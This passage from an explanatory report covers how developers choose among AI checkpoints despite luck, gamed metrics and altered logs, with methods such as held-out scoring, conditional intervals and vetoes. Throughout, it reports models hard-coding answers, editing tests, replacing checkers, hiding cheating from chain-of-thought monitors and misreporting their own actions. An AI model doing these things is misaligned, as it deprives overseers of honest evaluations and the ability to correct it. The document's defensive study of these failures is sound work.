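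On the 145 sound problems, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 hard-coded answers or wrote a partial shortcut 33 times. Codex with GPT-5 did so twice, and Gemini CLI never did, although it modified a test file once. Of Claude Code's 33 solutions, 26 failed the visible tests. The other seven raised its score on those tests by about 5 points, while gaming raised each of the other agents' scores by less than 1 point. Three of the seven also passed the hidden tests because the problem's test cases were poorly spread, so more tests from the same source would not have exposed them.

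A developer choosing among the three by visible score would have picked Codex, which gained less than average from gaming. Codex solved 77% of the problems honestly, compared with 42% for Claude Code, so differences in quality far outweighed differences in gaming. Checkpoints from one run are usually much closer, within 3.5 points in Chang and colleagues' median run, so a 4-point advantage from gaming could easily determine which one is chosen.

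Gaming was much more common on the nine defective problems, where honest solutions often could not pass. Codex hard-coded answers on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Gaming rates can therefore differ more between candidate models when the selection set has many faulty tests.

The evidence conflicts on whether better models game less. Gabor and colleagues found that among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones gamed less, though they caution that the gaming may have moved to harder problems. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* cites an experiment that used common benchmarks altered to be impossible, in which more capable models generally cheated more. In the covariance formula, Cov(G, Q) may be negative when a better model can solve the problem and positive when only skillful cheating succeeds.

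US government evaluators found lower rates in ordinary use. Hamin and Edelman report that cheating produced the solution in 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and in 0.1% to 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the type of cheating. The rate was 4.8% on an internal benchmark in which models attack software with known flaws. These rates are lower bounds because the tool that searched the logs may have missed cases.

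On the 498 SWE-bench tasks, CAISI found five successful cheats by o4-mini, two by o3 and none by GPT-5, Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528. The standard deviation of the cheating rate across these five models is therefore roughly 0.4 percentage points, close to the 0.5 points assumed in the earlier example. The agreement is partly luck, since the counts are tiny and these are rival products rather than one developer's candidates.

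Several models exploited the same few faulty tasks on the benchmark with the 4.8% rate. Gains that all the candidates share don't affect which one is chosen.

Attempts were much more common than successes. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, but no guess worked. A tendency to game the metric doesn't affect which candidate wins if it earns no points, but it would start to matter if the developer switched to a grader that could be fooled, such as one that doesn't restore edited test files.

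The effects are larger when answers are easy to find. NIST notes that Scale AI, another evaluator, caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and that blocking one website that hosted many of those answers lowered performance by about 15%.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes of four types. Exploitation rates varied widely among models, and a model's rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another. Developers therefore have to estimate G for the metric they will use to choose among candidates, rather than rely on the candidates' records on other metrics.

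### Recognizing a test

According to OpenAI, awareness of being in an evaluation has already influenced the results of alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3. This can bias selection if some candidates recognize tests more than others. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that, over a training run on general capabilities, a model mentioned being in an alignment evaluation more and more often. In the paper's test environment, the model also came to favor hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions. Late checkpoints of such a run could therefore score better on a safety test than early ones without being any safer.

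The developers found that neither whether a situation was real nor the purpose of the test seemed particularly important to the model, though they first thought it was considering whether the situation was real. OpenAI describes a broader pattern, in which training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward. A checkpoint that does this could adapt to any grader it can anticipate, including one that the developer uses only for the final choice. This would help it get chosen if the other candidates were worse at predicting what the grader rewards.

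### Two release decisions

Singh and colleagues documented that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. If the margin of error of about 20 points is a 95% interval, chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 10 points. Luck alone would then put the highest score among 27 equally good variants about 20 points above their true level on average.

A popular style could raise a model's score by more than the 20 points from luck. On the leaderboard's scale, a model that wins 55% of votes against an otherwise equal rival is rated about 35 points higher. If voters prefer its answers because they are chatty or flattering, those 35 points are gaming, provided that the developer wants something other than popularity. A new round of votes on the same variant would remove the 20 points from luck but leave the 35 from style. Singh and colleagues' test compared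 two identical copies, so it could not measure the effect of style.

In April 2025, OpenAI chose to release a ChatGPT update after mostly favorable tests, and the update proved more sycophantic than the model it replaced. This comparison covers only two candidates.

That is a single case, and it came to public attention because the choice went wrong. It also doesn't show how much of the update's apparent advantage came from sycophancy, because the update included other changes that users may have liked for good reasons.

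## Selection procedures that correct for luck

Fresh test items are enough to reveal luck, so statisticians can correct for it without knowing how a candidate earned its score. Some methods correct the winner's recorded score. Others change how the winner is chosen, usually by setting a stricter rule for replacing a model already in use.

### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

The simplest method uses two sets of items. The developer scores every candidate on the selection set, picks the highest, and then scores only that candidate on the reporting set. The second score is an unbiased estimate of Q + G, and an ordinary confidence interval around it is valid. This holds only if the reporting set is a fresh random sample of the same kind of items and the developer accepts the result. If the developer tries another checkpoint after a disappointing score, the reporting set has become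 part of the selection set.

Scoring the chosen checkpoint on new problems takes little extra computing. Choosing among twenty checkpoints with 300 problems requires 6,000 graded answers, and scoring the winner on 300 new problems requires 300 more. Hu and Tang's 64-item audit took even less computing. Finding the new problems is harder. If a developer has only 300 problems and uses half to choose a checkpoint and half to score it, the standard deviation of luck in each score rises from 2.65 to 3.7 points. This makes the choice less reliable and gives the reported score a margin of error of about 7 points.

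In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) used simulations based on a trial of job training at 13 American sites to estimate how much worse the choice can get. When they picked the best site using half of the data instead of all of it, its true effect on earnings was $514 lower on average, a loss of more than a quarter.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation uses every item for both purposes, but never at the same time. With five parts, it works like this:

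1. Set one part of the data aside.
2. Run the whole selection procedure on the other four parts, including any cross-validation it uses to compare settings, and train a model with the winning setting.
3. Score that model on the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside, and average the five scores.

The developer then runs the selection procedure once more on all the data to get the final model. The average of the five results estimates how well the procedure's winners perform on new data, not how well the final model itself performs. It is slightly pessimistic because each winner trained on only four fifths of the data. The average avoids the winner's curse only if every decision that uses scores happens inside step 2. Because the five results share training data, an interval that treats them as independent is usually too narrow.

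With twenty settings and five parts at both levels, the estimate takes 505 training runs, which rules it out for large language models. But choosing among finished checkpoints requires no retraining. A developer who has already graded twenty checkpoints on 300 problems can choose the best on 240, score it on the other 60, and repeat until each group of 60 has been held out once. This takes only arithmetic. Chang and colleagues did much the same when they averaged over 200 random halves.

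### The one-standard-error rule

Under the one-standard-error rule, the developer takes the highest score, subtracts its standard error (the standard deviation of the luck in it), and keeps every candidate that scores above the result. The developer then picks the simplest of these candidates, or applies another preference fixed in advance, such as the smallest model or the earliest checkpoint.

If the best of the twenty checkpoints scored 76%, its standard error would be about 2.5 points, and every checkpoint above 73.5% would remain a candidate. If the best and worst checkpoints were 3.5 points apart, that could be most of them. Selecting by score would then rule out few checkpoints, which is reasonable when the differences are mostly noise.

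The rule is a convention and guarantees nothing about errors. It helps if simpler candidates hold up better on new data, but it can give up a real improvement if they don't. It also uses the standard error of one score, although comparing two candidates depends on the standard error of the difference between their scores. If two checkpoints disagree on one problem in ten, that difference has a standard error of only 1.8 points on 300 problems. The chosen candidate's score still comes from the selection set, so the developer needs to test it on new items before reporting a score.

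### Why ordinary intervals fail for winners

An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of a score. For a candidate chosen in advance, there is a 2.5% chance that luck raises the score by more than that, which puts the whole interval above the true value. When the candidate is the top scorer among twenty equally good ones with independent errors, the interval avoids this only if luck raised none of the twenty scores that much, which has a probability of 0.975²⁰, or about 60%. The interval labeled 95% therefore covers the true value about 60% of the time, and nearly all of its misses are too high.

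The ordinary interval's coverage depends heavily on the number of candidates. With two equally good candidates, coverage is still 95%, though nearly all the misses are on one side. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, likewise shows reasonable coverage with two options and much lower coverage with 10 or 50. In the job-training simulations, the ordinary interval covered the winning site's true effect about 80% of the time.

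### A worked example with two candidates

Suppose checkpoint A scores 76 and checkpoint B scores 74, with independent, normally distributed errors that each have a standard deviation of 2 points. The ordinary 95% confidence interval for A is 76 ± 3.9.

Andrews and colleagues take into account that A won. Given B's score of 74, A must have scored above 74, or the developer would now be asking about B. A's score therefore comes from a bell curve with everything below 74 cut off. If A's true value is μ, the chance of a score of 76 or more, given that A won, is

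[1 − Φ((76 − μ)/2)] / [1 − Φ((74 − μ)/2)]

where Φ(x) is again the share of the standard bell curve below x. This chance rises with μ. The value of μ that makes it 2.5% is the lower end of the interval, 68.1, and the value that makes it 97.5% is the upper end, 79.9. The value that makes it 50% is 75.4, an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. The interval has 95% coverage among the occasions when A wins, and the same calculation gives 95% coverage among those when B wins. Statisticians call this conditional inference.

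The interval becomes very wide when the scores are close. Suppose B had scored 75.8. If A's true value were 40, it would very rarely beat 75.8, and when it did, the margin would usually be a fraction of a point. A score of 76 is therefore consistent with a very low true value, and the interval runs from 2 to 78. The bell curve is a poor approximation that far from its center, but the instability is real, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that near-ties can make these intervals infinitely long.

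The hybrid method of Andrews and colleagues limits this. It starts with a cautious interval, here roughly 70 to 82, wide enough that intervals of this kind would cover every candidate's true value at once 99.5% of the time. It then repeats the conditional calculation assuming the true value lies inside that interval, at a slightly stricter level to keep the total error at 5%. The guarantee is weaker, because coverage is 95% on average over all possible winners but can be lower for a particular one.

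| Method | 95% interval for A if B scored 74 | If B scored 75.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 to 79.9 | 72.1 to 79.9 |
| Conditional | 68.1 to 79.9 | 2 to 78 |
| Simultaneous (covers both candidates at once) | 71.5 to 80.5 | 71.5 to 80.5 |
| Hybrid | 70.2 to 80.0 | 70.0 to 78.2 |

The hybrid interval is more useful in larger pools than with only two candidates, where the simultaneous interval does about as well. In 50 American commuting zones, Andrews and colleagues applied the methods to choosing neighborhoods where poor children later earn more. The intervals averaged 1.1 percentile points wide with the ordinary method, 3.6 with the hybrid and 21.5 with the conditional method.

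Both corrections are very small when one candidate is far ahead. In the actual job-training trial, one site in San Jose led so clearly that correcting for the winner's curse changed its estimate by at most $3. A later attempt to replicate the program at 12 other sites found no gain in earnings, and Andrews and colleagues conclude that luck in the first trial can't explain the failure. So these methods can also show that a disappointing follow-up must be explained by something other than luck in the first trial.

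### Ignoring candidates that could not have won

The conditional and hybrid methods need to know how the candidates' errors are correlated. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, offer a method that works whatever the correlations are. It needs only a limit on how often any one score misses by a given amount. Their simple version finds the lower end of the interval as follows:

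1. Divide the 5% error allowance equally among all the candidates. This gives a radius wide enough to cover all of them at once (the Bonferroni correction).
2. Find the candidate furthest behind the winner. If it trails by no more than four times the radius, stop and use that radius.
3. Otherwise drop it, deduct a small amount from the allowance, and repeat with the rest.

The upper end uses twice the radius instead of four times, so it can be closer to the score. If all the other candidates are far behind, the method gives the ordinary interval.

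This version would help little with checkpoints from one run. With twenty checkpoints and a standard error of 2 points, the radius starts at 6 points, so a checkpoint would have to trail by about 24 points before the lower end of the interval could move. Zrnic and Fithian's full method can use the correlations between the errors when the developer knows them. It helps most when those correlations are strong, as they tend to be among checkpoints.

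The same calculation gives a list of candidates that might truly be the best. On Chatbot Arena data, at 90% confidence, it left six models that could have had the highest true win rate, while the Bonferroni correction left nine. A developer can reasonably choose among the listed candidates by cost or safety instead of score.

### Test sets that developers reuse

All of these intervals assume that the candidates existed before anyone saw the scores. They can fail when developers use one round of scores to design the next round of candidates.

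*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes limiting what a developer learns from each query about the reserved items. In this "reusable holdout", the developer never sees those items and queries them through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares a candidate's average score on the training data with its average on the reserved items. If the two are close, Thresholdout confirms only that, and otherwise it returns a score with calibrated random noise added.

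The noise and the brief answers keep the developer from gradually learning the quirks of the reserved items. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of valid answers can grow exponentially with the number of items, as long as the number of times the two averages disagree grows no faster than the square of the number of items. The proof assumes that the items are drawn independently and that each item's score is between 0 and 1.

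The method works best when the training score is reasonably accurate. A fine-tuned model that has memorized its training problems scores near 100% on them, so most questions about it would count as disagreements and use up the allowance.

The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015, is a scoring method for public leaderboards. It displays the best score so far, rounded to a fixed step, and updates this score only if a new submission beats it by at least one step. Otherwise the entrant sees the old score and learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

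A later revision of *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) explains that the Ladder's guarantee depends on how few bits are needed to describe the history of its answers. With a step of 5 points, the displayed score can rise at most 20 times, however many people enter. Later submissions can depend on the reserved items only through this history. If k bits describe it, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories, so the chance of a misleading score is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be for a model fixed in advance.

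Worst-case guarantees like this still require large test sets. With 1,000 submissions and a 5-point step, keeping every submission's score within 5 points of its true value with 95% confidence takes about 21,000 items, based on a count of the possible histories. If all 1,000 models had been fixed in advance, about 2,100 items would be enough. The Ladder also doesn't report real improvements smaller than a step, so it works poorly for choosing among checkpoints that differ by one or two points.

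### Reporting the result of a search

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, address developers who search through many prompts and want to report how good the result is. Their method, SIREN, starts when the search has ended:

1. Freeze the shortlist of prompts and score them all on items that the search did not use.
2. Split those items at random into two halves. Use one half to give each prompt a weight that rises with its score.
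3. Average the prompts' scores on the other half, using those weights.
4. Repeat for ten random splits and average the results.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the test items 2,000 times. This takes account of each item's effect on the weights as well as on the scores.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the resulting intervals are valid for large samples, including for comparisons between systems and search budgets chosen in advance. For this to hold, the weights must change smoothly with the scores. Picking a single winner violates this condition when scores are nearly tied, and in one simulation it lowered the coverage of the 95% intervals to 89.8%. With smooth weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

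SIREN estimates the expected score of a prompt drawn at random according to its weights, which may not match the score of the top prompt if a developer deploys that one. At the published setting, a prompt that is 10 points more accurate than another gets only about 11% more weight, so the reported figure is close to the shortlist's plain average.

The main experiment covered eleven language models on mathematics and law questions. In mathematics with random search, the winner's raw score was on average 3.1 points above SIREN's target. A method that removed luck by picking a single winner on half of the items and scoring it on the other half was still 2.3 points above the target. So at most about 0.8 of the 3.1 points was luck, and the rest was mainly the best prompt's real advantage over the average one. Zhang and colleagues caution that these gaps mix estimation error with differences between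 reporting rules.

### Testing each change as a bet

SIREN does not alter the search, whereas PACE (ZayxShawn, 2026), designed for agents that rewrite their own instructions, decides which changes to keep. PACE scores the current and proposed versions on the same items and ignores any item that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and, for each remaining item, bets half of what it has on the proposed version getting the item right. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the change if the money reaches 20 units.

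If the new version is no better, each bet is fair or unfavorable, so the expected amount never rises above one unit. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the amount ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. The program can check after every item and stop as soon as the amount reaches 20, which an ordinary significance test does not allow.

The program misses some real improvements. To accept a new version, it needs at least eight wins in a row, or ten wins if there is one loss. With this size of bet, the money tends to grow only if the new version wins more than 63% of the disagreements. Suppose a change raises accuracy by 2 points, winning on 6% of items and losing on 4%. It wins 60% of the disagreements, and the program would reject it more than half of the time, however many items were available. With smaller bets, the program would detect such changes more reliably but take longer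 to accept large improvements.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models with 40 items that the program reused in every round. In one experiment, the instructions contained a planted sentence that did serious harm, and removing it was the only large improvement available. PACE accepted only that change in all five runs for each of two models. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not help on fresh items. Both methods gained 57 points with the smaller model. With the larger model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but the greedy results varied so much that the difference could be chance. When the planted sentence did less harm, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE 14.

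In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied at random. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE made fewer than one change per run, and the scores stayed level. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did about as well, so most of the benefit came from using a statistical test at all. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline under greedy acceptance in their exploratory runs, but it did not recur in their pre-registered ones.

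The 5% limit applies to each candidate, so a run that tests 100 useless changes could accept five. It also holds only if nobody has used the items to choose the candidate. Hu and Tang point out that picking the best of several rewrites before testing it, or reusing the items from round to round, removes the guarantee. ZayxShawn's own experiments reused the items, and the paper treats the effect as an empirical question.

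### When the incumbent's luck protects the developer

Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, found a case in which reusing the selection set is safe. A developer uses a selection set to pick the best of several models, trains that model further, and wants to know whether the update improved it. Chen and Li compare the original and updated models partly on the selection set, rather than only on fresh items as is usually advised.

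Their argument builds on an effect that Hu and Tang call lock-in. Luck on the test items helped the chosen model (the parent) win, and that luck counts against an update tested on the same items, so a bad update is less likely to pass.

Reusing selection items also saves money because the developer already has the parent's answers to them. Each reused item requires one new answer, while a fresh item requires two. With 256 selection items and a budget of 256 new answers, reuse allows 256 comparisons instead of 128. With a budget of 334, the developer can reuse all 256 items and add 39 fresh ones, which allows 295 comparisons instead of 167.

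The test is a version of McNemar's. Let b be the number of items the update fixed and c the number it broke. The developer accepts the update if a fair coin tossed b + c times has at most a 5% chance of landing heads b or more times.

Chen and Li proved that if an update is no better than its parent, the chance of accepting it is at most 5%, whichever parent won. The theorem has these conditions:

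- The items are independent draws from one distribution, and any fresh items come from the same distribution.
- Each answer is simply right or wrong, and the same scoring applies to selection and audit.
- The developer keeps the parent with the highest score and breaks ties by a rule fixed in advance.
- The developer fixes the recipe, data and random seeds for every possible update without using the selection set. Only the winner's update needs to be trained.

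The proof allows any correlation between the candidates, which matters because checkpoints are usually correlated. It considers the items on which parent and update disagree. If the update fixed such an item rather than broke it, the parent got it wrong, which lowers the parent's score and makes it less likely to have won. Knowing that the parent won therefore makes fixes less likely, and the test needs fixes to accept an update.

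The condition on recipes excludes the common practice of studying the parent's mistakes on the selection set and training on similar problems, because this lets the set shape the update. Chen and Li give an example of a rule that uses the selection set to choose updates and breaks the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only one update, so errors can accumulate over a long series of updates.

The audit can also stop early without changing its decision. An update can't fix an item that its parent already got right, which limits how much it can gain on the remaining items. Once even the best possible results on those items wouldn't be enough for the update to pass, the developer can reject it and skip them.

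### The 224 cohorts

Chen and Li tested the audit on 224 cohorts, each with a set of parents and an update to the winner. Of these, 112 came from earlier experiments on inflecting words, such as forming the right past tense. The other 112 were new, and their audit decisions were fixed before anyone analyzed the test results. Of the new cohorts, 64 were on inflection with Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, and 48 were on Banking77, which involves sorting bank customers' messages, with Qwen3-8B. Half of the new cohorts' updates used a sound training recipe, and the other half used recipes meant to cause forgetting or overfitting.

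The table compares four policies on the new cohorts. The gain is in percentage points of accuracy over never updating.

| Policy | Banking77: sound updates accepted | Banking77: bad recipes accepted | Gain | Inflection: sound updates accepted | Inflection: bad recipes accepted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Li's audit | 22 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5.4 | 26 of 32 | 1 of 32 | 4.5 |
| Fresh audit, same budget | 21 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5.1 | 28 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 4.7 |
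| Accept any measured gain | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5.9 | 32 of 32 | 4 of 32 | 5.2 |
| Always update | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 | −11.4 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 2.6 |

Chen and Li's audit blocked nearly all the updates with bad recipes, and the one it accepted raised test accuracy by 1.9 points. But the study did not show that the audit chooses better than a fresh audit. The difference in gain between the two was +0.2 points on Banking77 (interval −0.9 to 1.4) and −0.2 on inflection (−0.7 to 0.3). Accepting any measured gain did best on average, because most of the sound updates were large improvements. That rule offers little protection otherwise, and Chen and Li put its chance of accepting a worthless update at roughly 33% to 50%.

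Their approximate theory explains why the two audits gave such similar results. When the budget equals the size of the selection set, reuse detects more improvements than a fresh audit only if the parent's luck hides less than about 29% of the true gain. Luck hid an average of 1.1 to 1.8 points in these studies, so reuse should help with gains above roughly 4 to 6 points. Most sound updates gained about 10 points or more, which is large enough for both audits to usually accept them.

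In the 112 older cohorts, where the fresh audit had more room to improve, Chen and Li's audit accepted 99 updates and the fresh one accepted 86. This raised accuracy by 1.0 point (interval 0.3 to 1.8). But every one of those updates improved test accuracy, so whichever audit accepted more would score higher. The comparison was also retrospective, and Chen and Li strengthened the fresh audit for some of these cohorts after the fact.

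The savings from early stopping are clearer. On Banking77, it would have skipped 96 of the 256 new answers, compared with 48 for the fresh audit, leaving 23% fewer to collect. On inflection, it would have skipped 46 of 334, compared with 26. Chen and Li calculated these savings from complete records and did not measure time or money.

### Gaming passes all of these tests

Each of these methods compares a score with the score the same metric would give on other items, so its guarantees apply to Q + G. Suppose a judge prefers long answers, and an update that only pads the model's answers wins 80% of the disagreements. PACE would typically accept the update after about 16 disagreements. Chen and Li's audit would accept it too, since 13 fixes and 3 breaks pass the test. Adding more items would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate would still be too high.

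These tests also make it harder to replace an incumbent that games the metric. A rival that doesn't game it already has to make up the points the incumbent gained by gaming, and the tests also require it to lead by a clear margin.

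## Selection procedures that resist gamed metrics and altered logs

None of these tests detect gaming, so the developer needs a second measurement that doesn't reward the same tricks. Ruling out tampering requires a record that the candidate could not have changed.

### Three scores for the winner

A developer can estimate both parts of the winning checkpoint's inflation from its scores on the selection set, on fresh items under the same metric, and under a trusted metric. The two metrics need comparable scales. For example, both could be the percentage of correct answers, with an LLM judge grading for the selection metric and human experts grading for the trusted one.

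Suppose the three scores are 82, 78 and 73. The 4-point drop from 82 to 78 is the estimated effect of luck, and the 5-point drop from 78 to 73 is the estimated effect of gaming. The winner's true quality is then about 73, 9 points below its logged score.

Both estimates are rough. With 300 fresh problems, the score of 78 has a standard error of 2.4 points, so luck could easily account for anywhere from −1 to 9 points. The estimate of gaming is more precise if the experts grade the same answers as the judge. If the judge is too generous on 7% of those 300 answers and too harsh on 2%, the 5-point gap has a standard error of 1.7 points. If the experts instead grade answers to 100 other problems, the standard error is 5 points and the gap could easily be due to chance.

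The experts may also be stricter than the judge with every candidate, which would look like gaming. To correct for this, the developer can run the same check on a few randomly picked losers before deleting them. If the gap between judge and experts averages 4 points among the losers, the winner's gap is only about 1 point above the pool's average. That difference estimates G(c) − Ḡ for one choice. Averaging it over many choices would show whether selecting by that judge favors gaming.

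The check fails if the trusted metric shares the first metric's flaws. Suppose the trusted metric is a second LLM judge that also likes long answers and gives the winner 4 of the 5 undeserved points. The scores are then 82, 78 and 77, and the developer concludes that gaming adds 1 point and that quality is 77. The developer can't detect the mistake from these three scores. The check also fails if a model recognizes tests and the experts' problems look like a benchmark. Grading the model's answers to real users' requests would help in that case.

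Tampering can contribute to either gap. If a candidate altered its logged score once, its score drops on a clean run and the developer mistakes the difference for luck. If it tampers every time the metric runs, the effect looks like gaming.

### Protecting the record

The most direct protection is to compute the score where the candidate can't reach it. A separate account or machine holds the scoring code and answer key, and receives only the candidate's answers or weights. The log can also be append-only, so that programs can add lines but cannot change or delete earlier ones. A program could still add a false number to an append-only log, so only the outside scorer should have permission to write to it.

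Before accepting the winning checkpoint, the developer can reload its saved weights and score it again on the original items with a clean copy of the code. This would expose the altered log in Mallen's example. Scores normally differ somewhat between runs if the model samples its answers at random. If one answer in ten changes between right and wrong, the score on 300 problems changes by a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so random sampling would not explain a 10-point drop. A developer who finds an altered score should rescore the whole pool, because that score may have determined which checkpoint won.

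A model can sometimes bypass scoring code even when it is kept in a protected file. The model in *Steering RL Training* replaced its checker without editing it, by writing a function with the same name. Running the model's code in one process and checking its output in another would close this loophole.

To detect tampering, Atinafu and Cohen compared a digital fingerprint of the evaluation script before and after each episode, recorded every file that the programs opened, and compared the reported metric with a trusted one. They did not treat a mismatch between the two metrics as proof of tampering. In control episodes where the agent changed nothing, the metrics still disagreed in 7 of 120 cases with one model and 4 of 120 with the other. They also left out agents that break through the operating system's protections, so their results assume that the isolation holds.

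Protected scoring doesn't stop a candidate checkpoint from reading hidden answers. Preventing that requires separate limits on file access. Neither measure fixes grader flaws, such as a bias toward long answers, or stops a checkpoint from scoring well by luck or by recognizing the test.

### Google's guidance for AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which language models repeatedly rewrite part of a program and an evaluator scores each version. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of advice for its users, recommends several of these protections:

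- Put the scoring logic in a separate file that the language model can't see.
- Check that the code outside the section open to change is still the same.
- Give no score to programs that use certain commands, such as those that reach the operating system.
- Run each program twice on the same input and confirm that the output is identical.
- Check the running time, because a program that finishes in microseconds has probably hard-coded the answer.
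- Score with fixed random seeds, and test the winners on held-out data after the experiment.

The first three items protect the scorer, and the next two look for specific tricks. A program that hard-codes its answers and then waits a second would pass the timing check. Fixed seeds make scores repeatable, so a program can't raise its score by rerunning until it gets lucky. But the same seeds favor the same programs in every round, and only the held-out data would reveal that advantage.

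If a score is a weighted sum of several parts, the search may raise one part and ignore the rest. Google Cloud advises lowering that part's weight, which may take two or three trial runs to calibrate. If the score subtracts a penalty for breaking a rule, a program may break the rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Google Cloud advises raising the penalty substantially and, if the problem continues, telling the model that solutions that break the rule are invalid regardless of score. If the evaluator enforces this, no gain elsewhere can make up for breaking the rule.

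### Choosing by one metric and vetoing by another

A developer can also hold back a second metric from training and checkpoint selection. After choosing a checkpoint by the first metric, the developer scores only that checkpoint on the second and rejects it if the score is below a threshold set in advance.

If each of twenty independent candidates has a 2% chance of gaming the first metric, the winner has at most a 33% chance of gaming it. Suppose the chance is 33%, and the reserved metric rejects 80% of winners that game the first metric and 10% of honest winners. By Bayes' rule, a winner that passes then has a 10% chance of gaming the first metric. If the reserved metric shares most of the first one's flaws and rejects only 30% of winners that game the first metric, the chance drops only slightly, from 33% to 28%.

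The developer must also obey the veto, unlike the *Agaram 2.5B* team, which waived one of its own release conditions. Expert testers had doubts about the sycophantic ChatGPT update, but OpenAI was not bound by their opinion.

### When two metrics fail together

In the 2026 discussion of training against chain-of-thought monitors, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that a developer with several imperfect measures of good behavior should use some for training and reserve others for evaluation. Training tends to leave the kinds of bad behavior that the measures used in training miss. The reserved measures are useful if they catch most of what remains.

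The essay quotes the researcher Neel Nanda on when this is likely to work. Suppose a developer penalizes a model using a probe that detects misbehavior from its internal activity. If the probe stays fixed during training, a new probe fitted afterward will probably still work. If the developer refits the probe every 100 steps, the model may learn internal patterns that are hard for any such probe to detect, and the new probe may fail too. By the same reasoning, a reserved LLM judge is less trustworthy if training has already used a series of similar judges, each revised to catch the tricks that fooled the last one.

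In a comment that the essay quotes, Bronson Schoen argues that everything depends on having a detector that training has not compromised. A developer who trains on a model's behavior can still inspect its chain of thought and its internal activity. After training on internal activity, the developer has nothing further to inspect, and bad behavior that seems to have vanished may only be hidden. Nanda replies that there are many ways to read a model's internals and that one may keep working when another fails. They disagree about how strongly the failures of different detectors are correlated, which experiments could test.

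The essay describes two relevant experiments. In the first, OpenAI trained a model against a monitor that read its chain of thought, and the model learned to cheat without revealing it there. The monitor could not see the model's actions, and one commenter argued that this made hiding intent the easiest way to satisfy the monitor. In the second, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws in code without alerting a monitor. The model used its reasoning to design subtler flaws when the monitor saw only the code, and to argue that the flaw was harmless when the monitor saw the reasoning. When Anthropic trained against both kinds of monitor at once, the model could no longer use its reasoning to do better without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning.

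The second result suggests that monitors with different weaknesses are hard to fool at the same time. Both experiments involve training, which can create a trick that satisfies a monitor. Selecting among twenty finished checkpoints can only favor a trick that one of them already has, so two metrics with different weaknesses should be at least as hard to fool in selection. Two LLM judges may be too similar for this to work.

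### Vetoes that add up to selection

A reserved metric loses its independence as the developer uses it. If the first winner fails on it, and the developer keeps trying runners-up or training new models until one passes, the reserved metric has helped to choose the model.

Suppose every candidate's true score on the reserved metric is one standard error below the passing threshold. Each candidate then has a 16% chance of passing by luck. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 58% with five candidates and 82% with ten. When the developer selects a candidate that passed, its score on the reserved metric is now subject to the winner's curse too.

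Revealing only whether each candidate passed slows overfitting to the reserved items. If the developer stops at the first pass and learns nothing else from those items, the chance that a bad candidate passes by luck is at most the number of candidates tried times the chance for one. This holds even if each failure influences the next design, because the only possible history before the first pass is a string of failures. For example, if a bad candidate has a 1% chance of passing by luck, the chance that one gets through in ten attempts is at most 10%.

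This limit doesn't cover models that game the reserved metric. Such a model will keep passing, and a developer who tries enough candidates may find one. MacDermott's calculation no longer applies once developers study why a model failed and change the next one to pass, because the reserved metric then shapes the models much as a training metric would. Developers can limit this by setting a maximum number of vetoes in advance and replacing the metric with a different kind of test once they reach it.

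### The veto of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example of a veto. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help.

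OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that a new model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

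A developer that chose only by capability would probably have released this model. A model that reports its actions inaccurately could also inflate any logged metric that relies on those reports.

The case shows that a veto can block a strong candidate, but not how much gaming the tests miss, because a model that behaved well only when tested would have passed. A pass also becomes weaker evidence if OpenAI keeps adjusting its training until a later model passes the same tests.

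### Choosing at random near the top

Another defense is to select less strongly. The developer ranks the candidates by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed this rule in a 2016 paper about AI systems that choose among actions, and called a system that follows it a quantilizer.

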